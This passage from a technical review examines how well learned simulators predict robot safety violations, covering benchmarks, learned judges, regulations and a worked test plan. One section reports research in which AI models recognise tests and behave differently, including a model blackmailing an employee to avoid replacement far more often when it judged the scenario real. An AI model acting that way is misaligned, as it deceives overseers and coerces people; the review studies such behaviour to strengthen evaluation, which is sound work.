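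These rankings can depend on details irrelevant to the task. When Nishizawa and colleagues cut a hole in the simulated ceiling, the two policies for putting tape into a box went from 15 and 14 successes in 80 runs to 1 and 9, reversing their order. Measures of image quality didn't reliably identify such cases. The best of the five quality-based methods correctly classified 32 of 45 rankings as reliable or unreliable, fewer than the 35 that would have been correct if every ranking had been called reliable.

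### Right order, wrong rates

The simulated success rates in the same study were off by 31 percentage points on average. In the ninth comparison, the simulator predicted success rates of 38% and 74% for the two policies, while the real rates were 40% and 35%. Nishizawa and colleagues don't claim to predict rates, because they built the simulator to choose between two policies. The Veo simulator also ranked policies well but predicted lower success rates than the real ones.

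A simulator that underestimates success can also underestimate harm, because a robot that never reaches for a glass can't knock it over. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 200 simulated household tasks, reports this effect in a comparison of policies. Three policies without training on these tasks appeared safe on 78% to 83% of runs. In half to four-fifths of those safe runs, the robot never touched any of the objects involved.

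The rate of safety violations is therefore a product of two factors:

violation rate = share of runs with contact × violation rate among those runs.

After further training on safe demonstrations, a policy called π0 committed violations in 25% of the cases where it acted, down from 30%, but it acted in 96% of cases, up from 56%. Its overall violation rate therefore rose from 17% to 24%. A simulator that makes policies too passive can thus give violation rates that are too low, even if it models every collision correctly.

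### Failures that recur on real robots

To find hazards like the touched hand and the scissors in the laptop, the Veo team generated scenes and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to discard any whose hazard was obvious from the image or the instruction alone. They also dropped requests that a filter could reject without running the policy, such as pouring bleach on an electronic device. The two predictions confirmed with props therefore show that the simulator can reveal dangers that appear only once the policy acts.

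The team published examples of these failures but did not report how often they occurred. They also restaged scenes in which the simulated robot had behaved dangerously. This can expose false alarms, but finding false-safe verdicts would require restaging scenes in which the simulated robot behaved well.

Simulators also reproduce some ordinary mistakes that policies make. In *RoboWorld*, one policy reached for the wrong object both in the generated video and on the real robot.

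Some failures can't occur in a simulator because of how it works. In the simulator of Nishizawa and colleagues, an object attaches to the gripper as soon as both fingers touch it, a rule they added because objects otherwise slipped slowly out of the gripper. The rule also prevents the slips that happen on real robots, so a test of whether a robot drops things would tend to give false-safe verdicts.

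### Success agrees, violations do not

The rankings above are all based on success, which is a poor guide to safety. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, reports that across benchmarks with a separate safety check, policies that complete more tasks are not safer.

Peng and colleagues compared simulated and real safety violations. Their simulator is hand-built rather than learned, and calculates contacts and fluid motion from physical equations. They wrote each safety requirement, such as that no object may fall over or be dropped, as a logical formula, and a program checked every simulated step against it.

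The comparison covers three policies, each run on a real robot arm and in simulation. In the task Clutter, the robot takes an object out of crowded tableware, and in Cabinet it opens a drawer and keeps the drawer's path clear. Each combination of policy, task and scene type (familiar or changed) forms a cell, giving twelve cells with 30 simulated and 30 real runs each. In half of the changed runs the target object looked different, and in the other half the objects were in new places.

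Across the twelve cells, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for task success, 0.88 for success without any violation, and only 0.09 for the violation rate. The overall success rate was 36% in simulation and 37% in reality, while the overall violation rate was 13% in simulation and 34% in reality.

The table gives the number of runs with a violation, first in simulation and then in reality, each out of 30.

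| Task and scene | π0.5 | π0 | GR00T N1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clutter, familiar | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 4 |
| Clutter, changed | 0 / 17 | 0 / 20 | 0 / 16 |
| Cabinet, familiar | 6 / 4 | 9 / 4 | 12 / 21 |
| Cabinet, changed | 4 / 19 | 6 / 14 | 9 / 4 |

In the familiar scenes, the simulator's overall violation rate was close to the real one, with 27 violations in 180 runs against 33 in reality. In the changed scenes, the simulator produced 19 violations and the real robot 90. Changing the scene therefore raised the real violation rate from 18% to 50%, while the simulated rate fell from 15% to 11%. The simulator was more accurate on the success rate, which fell from 44% to 28% in simulation and from 42% to 33% in reality.

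The correlation of 0.09 combines these two situations. It is about 0.8 within the six familiar cells and about −0.8 within the six changed cells. Six cells are too few to trust either number much, but the last row of the table shows where the negative sign comes from. In the changed Cabinet scenes, the simulator ranked π0.5 as the safest policy and GR00T N1.6 as the most dangerous, the reverse of the real order.

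In the changed scenes in Clutter, the simulated robot reached its goal in 41 runs, none with a violation. The real robot reached it in 49 runs, 28 of them with a violation. Passivity therefore doesn't explain the violations missing from the simulation.

If a safety property allows violations on at most 20% of runs, then based on the counts in the table, the simulator would pass nine of the twelve cells. Five of those verdicts would be false-safe, with real violation rates between 47% and 67%. The simulator would also raise two false alarms. All five false-safe verdicts come from changed scenes, so a developer who tested the simulator only in familiar scenes would have found none of them.

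### How much could be sampling noise

Thirty runs give only a rough estimate of a policy's violation rate. If a policy has 4 violations in 30 runs, its true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 30%. The difference between 6 and 9 simulated violations in Cabinet, for instance, could easily be due to chance.

Noise of this kind lowers a correlation, and we can estimate by how much. Across the twelve cells, the simulated counts have a variance of about 19.8, of which chance would account for about 2.8. For the real counts, the figures are 67.8 and 4.8. If the true rates were perfectly correlated, the observed correlation would then be about

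√((1 − 2.8/19.8) × (1 − 4.8/67.8)) = 0.89.

Noise within the cells therefore can't explain a drop to 0.09, and it is an even weaker explanation for the results in the changed Clutter scenes. If the simulated and real robots had the same violation rate in those scenes, the best estimate of that rate would be 29%, and the chance of seeing no violations in 90 simulated runs would be less than one in a trillion.

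The small number of cells is a more serious limitation. If the cells were a random sample of possible tests, the 95% interval for the correlation would run from about −0.5 to 0.6 for violation rates and from 0.7 to 0.97 for task success. This supports the conclusion that the simulator predicts success better than violations, but it doesn't establish that the true correlation for violations is near zero. Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because the cells share policies and tasks.

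The comparison also has problems that more runs would not fix. Each task used a single physical setup, which only approximately matched the simulated one. An operator judged the real runs, while a program judged the simulated ones. In the full benchmark, the program found no violations in 3,300 simulated Clutter runs by policies trained on the benchmark's demonstrations. Simulated tableware may be too stable, or the operator may have counted events that the program ignores. If one person judged videos of both kinds of run by the same rules, we could tell these explanations apart. Peng and colleagues call the comparison an initial study.

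Some violations looked the same in simulation and on the real robot. In Cabinet, GR00T N1.6 knocked over an object before it opened the drawer in both. For this hazard, the simulator showed the right kind of failure even though its rates were unreliable.

This simulator calculates contacts from physics, so its results don't show how often a learned simulator would miss a violation. The real-world tests of RoboWorld and the Veo simulator compared success, and the wax and rice experiments each covered one known hazard.

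### Motion and contact in learned simulators

A learned simulator can go wrong even before the robot touches an object, if the simulated robot doesn't move as commanded. *WorldSimProbe* (Co, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-source learned simulators for this on more than 18,000 cases. The reference was three conventional physics simulators, so the results don't measure agreement with real robots. This matters more for whether an object falls over than for whether an arm follows its commands, because the physics simulators may themselves be wrong about the fall.

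The learned simulators often reacted too weakly when the commands changed. In one test, Co and colleagues added growing errors to the actions of a robot that stacks cubes. In the reference simulator, the robot failed consistently once the error reached 0.05. In the learned simulators, it failed consistently only once the error reached 0.374 in LingBot-VA and 1.78 in Cosmos-3-Nano, about 36 times the reference value. Both learned simulators would have passed actions that fail in the reference. This test covered one task, but the curves for 50 other tasks also showed weakened responses.

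Unfamiliar behaviour made the predictions worse. All six simulators reproduced the motion of fully trained policies better than that of partly trained ones, by 11 to 16 points on a 100-point scale. They also became less accurate as the commanded motion became less typical of the scene.

Co and colleagues then tested contact, including cases where the scene looked as though the robot was about to touch an object but the commands ruled it out. The simulators handled only 39% of these cases correctly on average, mostly because the object moved anyway. They did better when the object was merely close to the arm's path (55%) or was an extra object in the scene (75%).

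When contact did occur, the simulators often showed the wrong kind of motion. They reproduced a tap in 41% to 57% of cases, depending on the simulator, but none reproduced an object being knocked over in more than 8% of cases. A simulator that invents contact would tend to cause false alarms, while one that shows a glass sliding instead of toppling would cause false-safe verdicts. We can't assume these errors cancel out, since they affect different runs.

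Ordinary tests of success can hide such differences. Co and colleagues used three of the simulators to generate training data for one task. The policies trained on this data succeeded on 78% to 86% of standard runs. On unusual runs, they succeeded 53%, 34% and 21% of the time, with more accurate simulators leading to higher success rates.

### When the judge is also a model

People can judge the safety of a few hundred generated runs by watching the videos, but large tests usually rely on another model, whose errors add to the simulator's. Co and colleagues used a vision-language model to check whether simulated robots had followed unusual commands. It classified 92% of the runs as successful, while people classified 42% that way.

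Developers often justify using a learned judge by citing its agreement rate, the share of runs on which it agrees with people. Wan and colleagues point out that this rate doesn't show whether the judge or the person was wrong when they disagreed, or how large the margin of error is. The rate also applies only to the kind of run it was measured on. For example, one judge was eight percentage points less accurate on generated videos than on real recordings of the same tasks, because the simulator's visual errors caused it to make mistakes. Of the thirteen benchmarks and evaluation systems that Wan and colleagues audited, two used a learned judge on generated videos without measuring its errors on such videos.

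Even a fairly accurate judge can give very wrong rates when violations are rare. Suppose it detects 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of safe runs. For a policy that violates the safety property on 1% of runs, it reports

0.9 × 1% + 0.05 × 99% = 5.9%.

For a policy with a true violation rate of 3%, the judge reports 7.6%. It ranks the policies correctly, but most of the violations it reports are false positives. If it also flags unusual but harmless movements more often, the ranking can be wrong.

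A policy trained against a judge can learn to score well without doing the task. Wan and colleagues note that this can also invalidate the judge's calibration, which assumes that new runs resemble the old ones. They propose scoring an early and a late version of the policy with both the training judge and a panel of judges not used in training. If the score rises by 20 points with the training judge but 5 with the panel, the panel's scores support only a quarter of the improvement. According to the survey, robotics researchers have not yet measured how far a policy can be trained against a learned judge before the judge's score stops reflecting how well the policy does the task.

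### Simulated tools for language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by calling software tools, for example to send an email, delete a file or transfer money. Testing an agent on real accounts could cause damage, so developers often use a second language model to simulate the tools. The second model takes a tool's description and the agent's request, then generates a plausible response. This makes it a learned simulator, although it wasn't trained on records of the particular tool.

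*Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) tested an early simulator in which a language model imitates tools. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures it found could also happen with real tools. The team then tried to reproduce seven severe failures from a simulated command line on a real one, and succeeded with six. As with the Veo props, they started from failures the simulator had found, so the results give little information about dangers it missed. Today's models are much more capable and probably imitate tools better, but these figures don't measure how well.

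Agents can also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. A simulator might predict the consequences of every action perfectly and still give a false-safe verdict, because the agent acts differently outside the test. This breaks the condition that a policy must receive the same observations in the simulator as in reality.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models could tell tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts. Given one test and one example of real use, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Both models and people recognised tests of agents more easily than tests in ordinary conversation.

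Models can behave very differently when they conclude that they are being tested. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers at Anthropic placed models in a fictional company where an agent could blackmail an employee to avoid being replaced. They told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was a test. It used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test. This belief may not explain the whole difference, because the runs may have differed in other ways. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) describes a more direct test of the belief's effect. When researchers suppressed internal patterns linked to recognising tests, the model misbehaved more often in some scenarios.

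Running the same test more times doesn't solve this problem. Suppose an agent would do harm on 10% of real tasks but recognises 80% of test runs and does no harm in them. The test then measures a harm rate of 2%, however many runs it includes, and the agent would pass a safety limit of 5%.

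## Declaring a simulator's use and the evidence it requires

The household simulator of Peng and colleagues predicted violation rates fairly well in familiar scenes and badly in changed ones. Such a simulator can be called valid or invalid only for specified scenes. Engineers reached this conclusion long before simulators could learn from video, and several industries now expect developers to write down what a simulator is for before anyone relies on it.

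### Accreditation for a stated use

In 1997 the computer scientist Osman Balci described a process called verification, validation and accreditation. Verification checks that the developers built the model correctly, for example that the program solves the equations they chose. Validation checks that the model behaves enough like the real system for its purpose. Accreditation is an official decision to allow the model's use for one specific purpose.

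Under the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' standard V&V 40 (2018), which covers computer models of medical devices, developers write down the question they need to answer and the model's "context of use", meaning its role and scope in answering that question. They also assess the risk of relying on the model, which depends on how much weight it has compared with other evidence and how much harm a wrong decision could do. If a cart simulator only helps engineers choose which braking points to try on a real floor, a rough model will do. If it is the only evidence that the cart won't hit anyone, they need far stronger evidence that they can rely on it.

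The US Food and Drug Administration adopted this approach in its 2023 guidance on simulation in submissions for medical devices. The guidance recommends that companies describe the question, the context of use, the risk and the evidence that the model is credible. It covers models built on physics or known mechanisms but excludes purely machine-learning models. A draft from January 2025 applies the approach to AI models that support decisions about drugs.

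ISO 21448 (2022), a car industry standard on the safety of the intended functionality, covers hazards that arise although nothing has broken. For example, a camera with no fault might still fail to distinguish a white lorry from the sky. Developers document what the system should do, its limits and the conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour. Oefinger and colleagues apply to simulators the standard's principle that developers should treat anything beyond the declared limits as a source of risk.

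Policy researchers have recently made similar proposals for world models. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2026), in *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, want safeguards to depend on where a model is used, because companies could easily game or outgrow rules written for each class of model. They also conclude that no existing benchmark is adequate for approving a world model for safety-critical use. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* lists questions that anyone deploying a world model should be able to answer, including where the model stops being reliable, who approved the evidence and who can stop the deployment.

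### What the UN rules require in writing

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) contains a detailed list for cars. (UNECE is the UN Economic Commission for Europe, which oversees international vehicle rules.) The regulation has been in force since September 2024 and covers driver assistance, where the driver remains responsible. An annex recommends that manufacturers who use simulation write a "simulation handbook". Among other things, it should contain:

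- the objective of the tests and the part that simulation plays in them
- the modelling assumptions and the limitations that follow from them
- a list of the scenarios for validating the simulation
- the tolerated difference between simulated and real results, with a justification
- the sources of uncertainty and their combined effect on the results
- the data and software version behind each result, and the training of the people who produced it

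The tolerated error has to suit the objective. An error of 10 cm is acceptable for a cart that stops 43 cm before the line, but not for one that stops 5 cm before it. If the results are uncertain, the manufacturer has to add a safety margin. As in V&V 40, how thorough the assessment is depends on how much the simulation influences the decision and on the consequences of an error.

Parts of this list fit a learned simulator poorly. UNECE defines verification as comparing a program with its conceptual and mathematical models, which the developers of a video simulator never wrote down. They also can't validate the sensors, the vehicle and the surroundings separately, which the annex allows. Other items carry over easily. For instance, testers must be able to repeat a random simulation exactly, so the developers would have to store its random seed.

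The rules for driverless cars are newer. UNECE's vehicle forum adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). They consist of UN Regulation 185 and a parallel text under a different treaty, Global Technical Regulation 26. Regulation 185 isn't yet in force. In a notification of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties to the regulation's treaty six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it takes effect at the end of January 2027.

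UN News (2026) reports that virtual testing tools will have to meet strict credibility criteria. According to London's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, the draft of the global regulation requires manufacturers to document the scope, assumptions, limitations and uncertainties of their simulation tools, estimate numerical errors and explain any discrepancy from real tests. The draft sets no fixed level of fidelity, but quality must be proportionate to the risk. The version put to the vote added a paragraph on the scope and limitations of each toolchain, or set of simulation tools, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary on a website that tracks vehicle rules.

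Regulation 185 also requires evidence of coverage. *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, published by Foretellix, a company that sells testing software, quotes the relevant paragraphs. Manufacturers must explain how they select scenarios and which metrics and targets they use to decide that the tests cover the car's intended operating conditions well enough. Assessors then judge the virtual, track and road tests together.

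A UN workshop recently discussed whether virtual tests could replace physical ones in other vehicle rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the workshop left some issues unresolved, including credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins.

### The action-coverage gap

A manufacturer could test a car in every kind of weather and traffic and still rely on a simulator trained on very few examples of the actions the car takes. Suppose the training recordings contain 10,000 moments when a pedestrian steps into the road, and the human drivers swerved in 20 of them and braked in the rest. If the policy under test tends to swerve, the simulator's verdict depends on those 20 examples, and simulating more pedestrians doesn't add to them.

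Oefinger and colleagues call this the action-coverage gap. A simulator typically learns *p*(*o*′ | *o*, *a*), the probability of the next observation *o*′ given the current observation *o* and the action *a*. It learns this only from the combinations of *o* and *a* that the logging policy produced, and it extrapolates to all others. Statisticians face the same problem when they use one policy's data to estimate how well another policy would do, and their estimates hold only where the two policies overlap.

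Overlap isn't always enough. Oefinger and colleagues describe a simulator as reliable for the combinations that the logging policy tried, but the log of the cart's operators is a counterexample. It contains plenty of fast runs and still leads to an overrun rate that is far too low, because it doesn't record the wet floors that made the operators slow down. A declaration should therefore also record how the people or programs in the log chose their actions.

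### Five levels of evidence

Oefinger and colleagues propose a five-level ladder, from L0 to L4, for deciding when a learned simulator's verdicts count as evidence. A simulator has to satisfy each level before it can reach the next.

L0 concerns only the quality of the generated video. A simulator that can't produce a stable picture of the road is no use for testing a policy that drives by camera, but a good picture doesn't support any claim about safety.

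At L1, different actions by the policy must lead to different results in the simulated world. A cart simulator passes if the cart slows down when the policy brakes and rolls on when it doesn't. It would still pass if the cart stopped in half the true distance.

L2 is the first level at which a verdict can be valid. The developers declare a time horizon and an envelope, which is the range of conditions the training data covered. Within these limits, the simulator's reactions must match reality. It must also detect inputs from outside the envelope and give no verdict on them. The operating limits of a learned simulator depend on its data, whereas engineers choose those of a conventional simulator when they design it.

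L3 is about failures at the edge of the envelope and beyond. If a simulated car crashes there, the testers need a way to tell whether the policy drove badly or the simulation was wrong. They could calibrate it on records of real failures, such as times when a safety driver had to take over. Verdicts from outside the envelope remain inadmissible even at L3.

At L4, the developers have to show that simulator results correlate with real results inside the envelope before a verdict counts as evidence in a safety case. Even a perfect correlation allows false-safe verdicts, so a safety tester would also need a limit on those.

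### A trial with two driving models

Oefinger and colleagues tried the lower levels on Vista (2024) and Epona (2025), two open video models that generate driving video from a commanded path. They used 400 recorded street scenes, spread evenly over eight manoeuvres such as turning, speeding up and stopping. For each scene, they gave the model a command, generated a video and used a separate trained network to identify the manoeuvre and path in the video.

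Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), the measure of visual quality, compares statistical features of generated and real videos. The horizon in the last row is the longest time over which the average distance from the commanded path stayed within 1.8 m, half the width of an American lane.

| | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| FVD (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Share of videos that show the commanded manoeuvre | 0.33 | 0.54 |
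| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Share that end within 3 m of the commanded end point | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Horizon | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista's videos looked better, but Epona followed commands better and for twice as long. Someone choosing between them by FVD, a measure of video quality, would have picked the worse simulator for testing a policy.

The difference in following commands is too large to be chance with 400 scenes per model. The 5% difference in FVD is less certain because it comes without a margin of error, although a second measure, more sensitive to motion, also favoured Vista (51.6 against 86.1). A third, which compares the paths in the generated videos with real ones, slightly favoured Epona. The Vista videos came from an earlier benchmark, while the researchers generated the Epona videos themselves and had to convert the commands into Epona's format.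 With only two models, the trial shows that the model with better visual quality isn't always the one that follows commands better, but it can't show how often this happens.

Both models count as reaching L1, because the test requires only that they follow commands significantly more often than chance, which is one time in eight. This threshold is so low that Vista passed even though two-thirds of its videos showed a different manoeuvre from the one commanded. Both models were also poor at starting and stopping, and any test of emergency braking depends on stopping.

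The horizons allow more error than they appear to. Oefinger and colleagues chose the limit of 1.8 m so that the simulated car would stay in its lane, but they applied it to the average error over the whole path. If the error grows steadily from zero, the final error is twice the average, so the car could end up 3.6 m, a full lane width, from where it should be. The error can also lie along the road, and a car that stops 3.6 m too far forward may hit someone without leaving its lane. Even taken at face value, Vista's horizon is too short to cover a stop from 50 km/h, which takes 2 seconds when braking at 7 m/s².

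The trial covered L0, L1 and one part of L2. The researchers didn't compare the models' reactions with measured vehicle dynamics, or check whether the models could detect and refuse unfamiliar inputs, so most of L2 is untested. They tested nothing at L3 or L4. So neither model has reached a level at which its verdicts would be admissible.

### Eight levels, and claims that go beyond the evidence

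In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) arrange the evidence on a ladder of eight levels. They based the ladder on a survey of what researchers already measure, and it covers uses other than testing, such as planning and training. The last column of the table gives the closest level on Oefinger and colleagues' ladder.

| Level | Question | Closest level |
|---|---|---|
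| L0 Visual plausibility | Does the video look real? | L0 |
| L1 Logged-future prediction | Does the prediction match recordings that the model hasn't seen? | None |
| L2 Semantic alignment | Does the video fit the instruction and the scene? | None |
| L3 Physical plausibility | Do objects obey everyday physics? | None |
| L4 Action controllability and counterfactual fidelity | Does a different action cause the correct change? | L1 and part of L2 |
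| L5 Reward, value and outcome fidelity | Does the model predict success, progress and violations correctly? | None |
| L6 Policy evaluation and ranking | Do policies do as well in the model as in reality? | L4 |
| L7 Policy optimization and planning | Do people or agents make better decisions with the model? | None |

Yu and colleagues argue that papers frequently present a model as useful for decisions when the evaluation shows only that its videos look good or match recordings. A model can generate convincing videos and still rank policies wrongly.

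Yu and colleagues' tables give some support for this. They list 20 works that use a model mainly to train or improve policies. All 20 measure how well the final policy does, but only five test whether the model responds correctly to a change of action. When a policy improves, it is therefore often unclear whether the improvement came from the model predicting the effects of actions well or from another part of the system, such as the reward or the choice of data. Yu and colleagues concede that final success may be enough for engineers who only want the better of two systems. They don't count how many papers overclaim, so "frequently" is an impression from their reading.

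Safety claims can have the same mismatch. Yu and colleagues place the Veo study at L6 because it compared policy rankings, and they describe its safety findings as qualitative. A developer who cited those rankings as proof that the simulator detects hazards would be using evidence about success to support a claim about harm.

They propose that developers declare a "decision contract", which names the tasks, the class of policies, the form of the actions, the time horizon and the intended use. This is close to a declared task, but it doesn't include an error tolerance, and without one nobody can tell whether a measured error is small enough.

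### When each ladder first requires an intervention

Setting an action in a simulator provides evidence about reality only if testers compare the result with what the same action does in reality. Yu and colleagues first require this comparison at their L4. Ideally, testers would return the real system to the same starting state several times, try a different action each time and check whether the simulator predicts the differences in outcome. This is easy when a conventional simulator stands in for reality but hard with a real robot, so Yu and colleagues accept approximations, such as carefully resetting objects on a table.

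On the other ladder, L1 requires only that different actions have different effects. The trial was somewhat stricter and checked whether each video matched its command. But in dangerous situations, following commands perfectly can make a simulator wrong, because the real cart may not do what it is commanded to do. For example, if the policy commands the cart to stop within 0.77 m on the wet floor, a simulator that follows the command would show it stopping in that distance, while the real cart would slide for 1.53 m.

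Real effects first matter at L2, where Oefinger and colleagues want developers to check the simulator's reactions against measurements, for instance of how a vehicle moves. But their table of required evidence for L2 lists only the declared envelope, the horizon and the detection of unfamiliar inputs, so a developer who followed it could claim L2 without making any such comparison. Only the stricter reading, which requires the comparison, justifies calling a verdict valid at this level.

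Neither ladder has a level for interventions on conditions, such as wetting the floor or sending a pedestrian into the road. Oefinger and colleagues treat conditions as part of the envelope, and Yu and colleagues ask developers to report which changes in the environment they tested. The declared task must therefore specify the changes that matter, and the evidence must include real tests of them where possible.

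### If people ignore the declaration

A written declaration doesn't stop anyone from using a simulator for something else. Suppose one team validates a cart simulator for dry floors and declares that use. A year later, another team needs to test the cart on wet floors before a deadline but has no wet floor to test on. Because the simulator produces a convincing video of one, the team may rely on it without ever reading the declaration.

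The official rules mostly make such misuse easier to detect. Under the annex to Regulation 171, manufacturers deliver the handbook with each release of the simulator and keep every result traceable to the version and settings that produced it. Assessors may also run their own tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed an explanation for Regulation 185 that assessors' virtual tests should stay within the scope and capability of the toolchain. London points out that the authorities could also review the whole chain of evidence after an accident. The threat of such a review may deter a careless team, but someone may already have been hurt by the time it takes place.

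L2 requires refusal, so the simulator checks each request and gives no verdict if the input is unfamiliar. But it can't detect an unfamiliar condition that its inputs don't capture, and they may not capture the state of the floor. A person also has to compare the planned test with the declaration, especially for conditions that the simulator can't represent.

### A boundary that is only statistical

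Engineers can declare that a conventional simulator is valid up to 3 m/s on floors with a friction coefficient of at least 0.3. A learned simulator has no such clear limits, because it gradually becomes less reliable as situations become less like its training data, and nobody can list in advance all the ways they might differ. Oefinger and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest detecting unfamiliar inputs with conformal prediction, or by training several models and looking for inputs on which they disagree. They also report that no general method yet works for different kinds of robots.

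A statistical detector misses some unfamiliar cases. If 1% of test runs lie outside the envelope and the detector catches 90% of them, the simulator still gives unsupported verdicts on 0.1% of all runs. That may be harmless if the safety property allows an accident on 1 run in 20, but if the limit is 1 in 10,000, the undetected runs alone could cause ten times as many accidents as allowed. The testers would have to count that 0.1% as possible accidents or find better evidence.

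The objection is weaker against the declaration itself, because developers can state the intended use in ordinary engineering terms, such as speeds, floors and loads, even if the limits of the simulator's competence are unclear. They then have to show, with a stated confidence, that the simulator is accurate enough throughout that range. If they can't, they can narrow the range or run real tests in the part where they lack evidence.

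### Independent properties on one ladder

The trial gives reason to doubt that each level builds on the one below, as a ladder suggests, because the model with the better videos was worse at following commands. Some simulators, such as LeWM, predict only latent states and produce no videos, so requiring every simulator to pass a visual quality test first would exclude them for a reason unrelated to their verdicts. L3 and L4 also seem separable, because developers can compare simulated and real results without a method for assigning blame.

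Oefinger and colleagues reply in part by treating L0 as a minimum that a simulator either meets or doesn't, so a prettier video earns no extra credit. They leave open whether their levels are in the right order and whether they are sufficient together. Yu and colleagues say outright that a model may do poorly at low levels and well at high ones. They recommend reporting a separate score for each level, and if someone insists on a single number, they suggest

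*S* = *G*₄*G*₅*G*₆(*w*₄*S*₄ + *w*₅*S*₅ + *w*₆*S*₆ + *w*₇*S*₇).

*S*₄ to *S*₇ are the scores at L4 to L7, and the weights *w* set how much each score counts. Each gate *G* is 1 if the model passes that level and 0 if it fails, so one failure makes the total zero. Visual quality isn't in the formula, so a beautiful video can't make up for a wrong response to braking.

Gates suit safety testing better than a strict ladder because developers can choose them to match the declared task. A simulator needs a gate for training only if engineers use it to train policies as well as to judge finished ones. Above the gates, the formula could still let a high score for ranking policies make up for a mediocre score on predicting violations, so a safety tester would give false-safe verdicts a separate gate.

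## A worked test plan for a safety decision

Suppose engineers have trained a policy for a robot arm that puts cups away on kitchen shelves. They may deploy it only if the arm drops, knocks over or hits something in at most 10% of runs. They have a learned simulator, three test kitchens and time for a few hundred real runs. The calculations apply to any policy and any limit.

### Writing the declaration

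Before any test, the engineers write down the declared task and the rule for deciding.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy | Version 12, with fixed weights, camera positions and control rate |
| Conditions | Forty kinds of cup, wet or dry, in three kitchens, drawn at random in the proportions expected in use |
| Time horizon | 30 seconds from the first movement |
| Safety property | A violation (a drop, a knock or a hit) in at most 10% of runs |
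| Error tolerance | A policy above 10% passes at most 2.5% of the time; a policy at 5% passes at least 80% of the time |
| Decision rule | Pass only if the upper end of the 95% interval for the real violation rate is below 10% |

The declaration covers a single policy. If the engineers tested five and deployed the best performer, they would have to correct for that choice. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) shows this with a simulated robot hand. The simplest correction is to use a 99% interval instead of a 95% one for each of the five policies.

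Next, the engineers choose the weakest relation between simulator and reality that is enough for the decision. They need only the violation rate of one policy, and they will use real trials to correct the simulated rate. This correction works even if the simulator is unsound, so they don't have to establish soundness, let alone causal faithfulness. But the simulator reduces the number of real trials they need only if its violations tend to occur in the same runs as the real ones. They would need interventional consistency for any condition they wanted to judge from simulation alone, but this plan has no such condition, because the real trials include wet cups and all three kitchens.

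### Checking actions that are rare in the log

Suppose the simulator's training log contains 10,000 grasps, only 30 of them by the rim of the cup, but the new policy grasps one cup in ten by the rim. Before doing hundreds of real runs, the engineers should check whether the simulator can simulate a failed rim grasp.

Many robot simulators overestimate how often a policy succeeds. *DreamTrue* (2026) tested this with 240 action sequences from four policies, using a conventional simulator as the reference. A baseline video model often showed the task completed after a failed grasp. On the line fitted to the baseline's results, a policy that succeeded 10% of the time in the reference simulator appeared to succeed 18% of the time. A model trained further on counterfactual actions had an average success-rate error of 7.1 percentage points, compared with 12.9 for the baseline.

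*World Models Dream of Success* (2026) describes a test that the engineers can copy. It uses pairs of actions, one that led to success and one to failure. The simulator predicts the result of the failing action, and the test checks whether this prediction is closer to the recorded success or the recorded failure. Only 10 of the 30 pairs in that evaluation were new to the retrained model, so the engineers should set their own test pairs aside before any training.

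For the cup robot, the testers stage rim grasps, early releases and fast movements with plastic cups, and compare each with the simulator's prediction. They also run an older version of the policy, a deliberately clumsy one and one that never moves. If the simulator gives all of them about the same violation rate, it won't be much help. These runs don't count towards the estimate for version 12, because they don't come from version 12 in ordinary use.

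### Paired trials and the corrected estimate

The engineers draw 2,200 starting layouts at random from the declared conditions and choose 200 of them, again at random, for real trials. They simulate all 2,200. This gives 200 pairs, each with one real and one simulated run from the same layout, and 2,000 further simulated runs.

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) advise using the same random seed in both runs of a pair if the policy chooses at random. They also simulated 20 slightly different starting positions for each real one and averaged the results, because a shift of a centimetre can change how a run ends. For simplicity, the cup robot has one simulated run per layout.

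In the 2,000 further runs, the simulator shows 80 violations, or 4%. The pairs come out as follows.

| | Real violation | No real violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated violation | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| No simulated violation | 8 | 184 | 192 |
| Total | 14 | 186 | 200 |

Prediction-powered inference combines the two sets of runs. It starts with the simulated rate and adds the average difference between real and simulated outcomes in the pairs:

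4% + (14 − 8)/200 = 4% + 3% = 7%.

If the simulator misses many violations, the correction from the pairs offsets those misses on average. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any simulator, provided that the engineers chose the real layouts at random and did not train the simulator on the results.

The interval depends on how much the differences vary. The difference is +1 in eight pairs, −1 in two and 0 in the rest, so its variance is 10/200 − 0.03² = 0.0491. The simulated outcomes have a variance of 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0384. The standard error of the estimate is

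√(0.0491/200 + 0.0384/2,000) = 1.63%,

and 1.96 standard errors on either side give a 95% interval from 3.8% to 10.2%. The 200 real runs alone would give 3.5% to 10.5%. The simulator has therefore narrowed the interval by only about a tenth, which is what 46 more real runs would have achieved.

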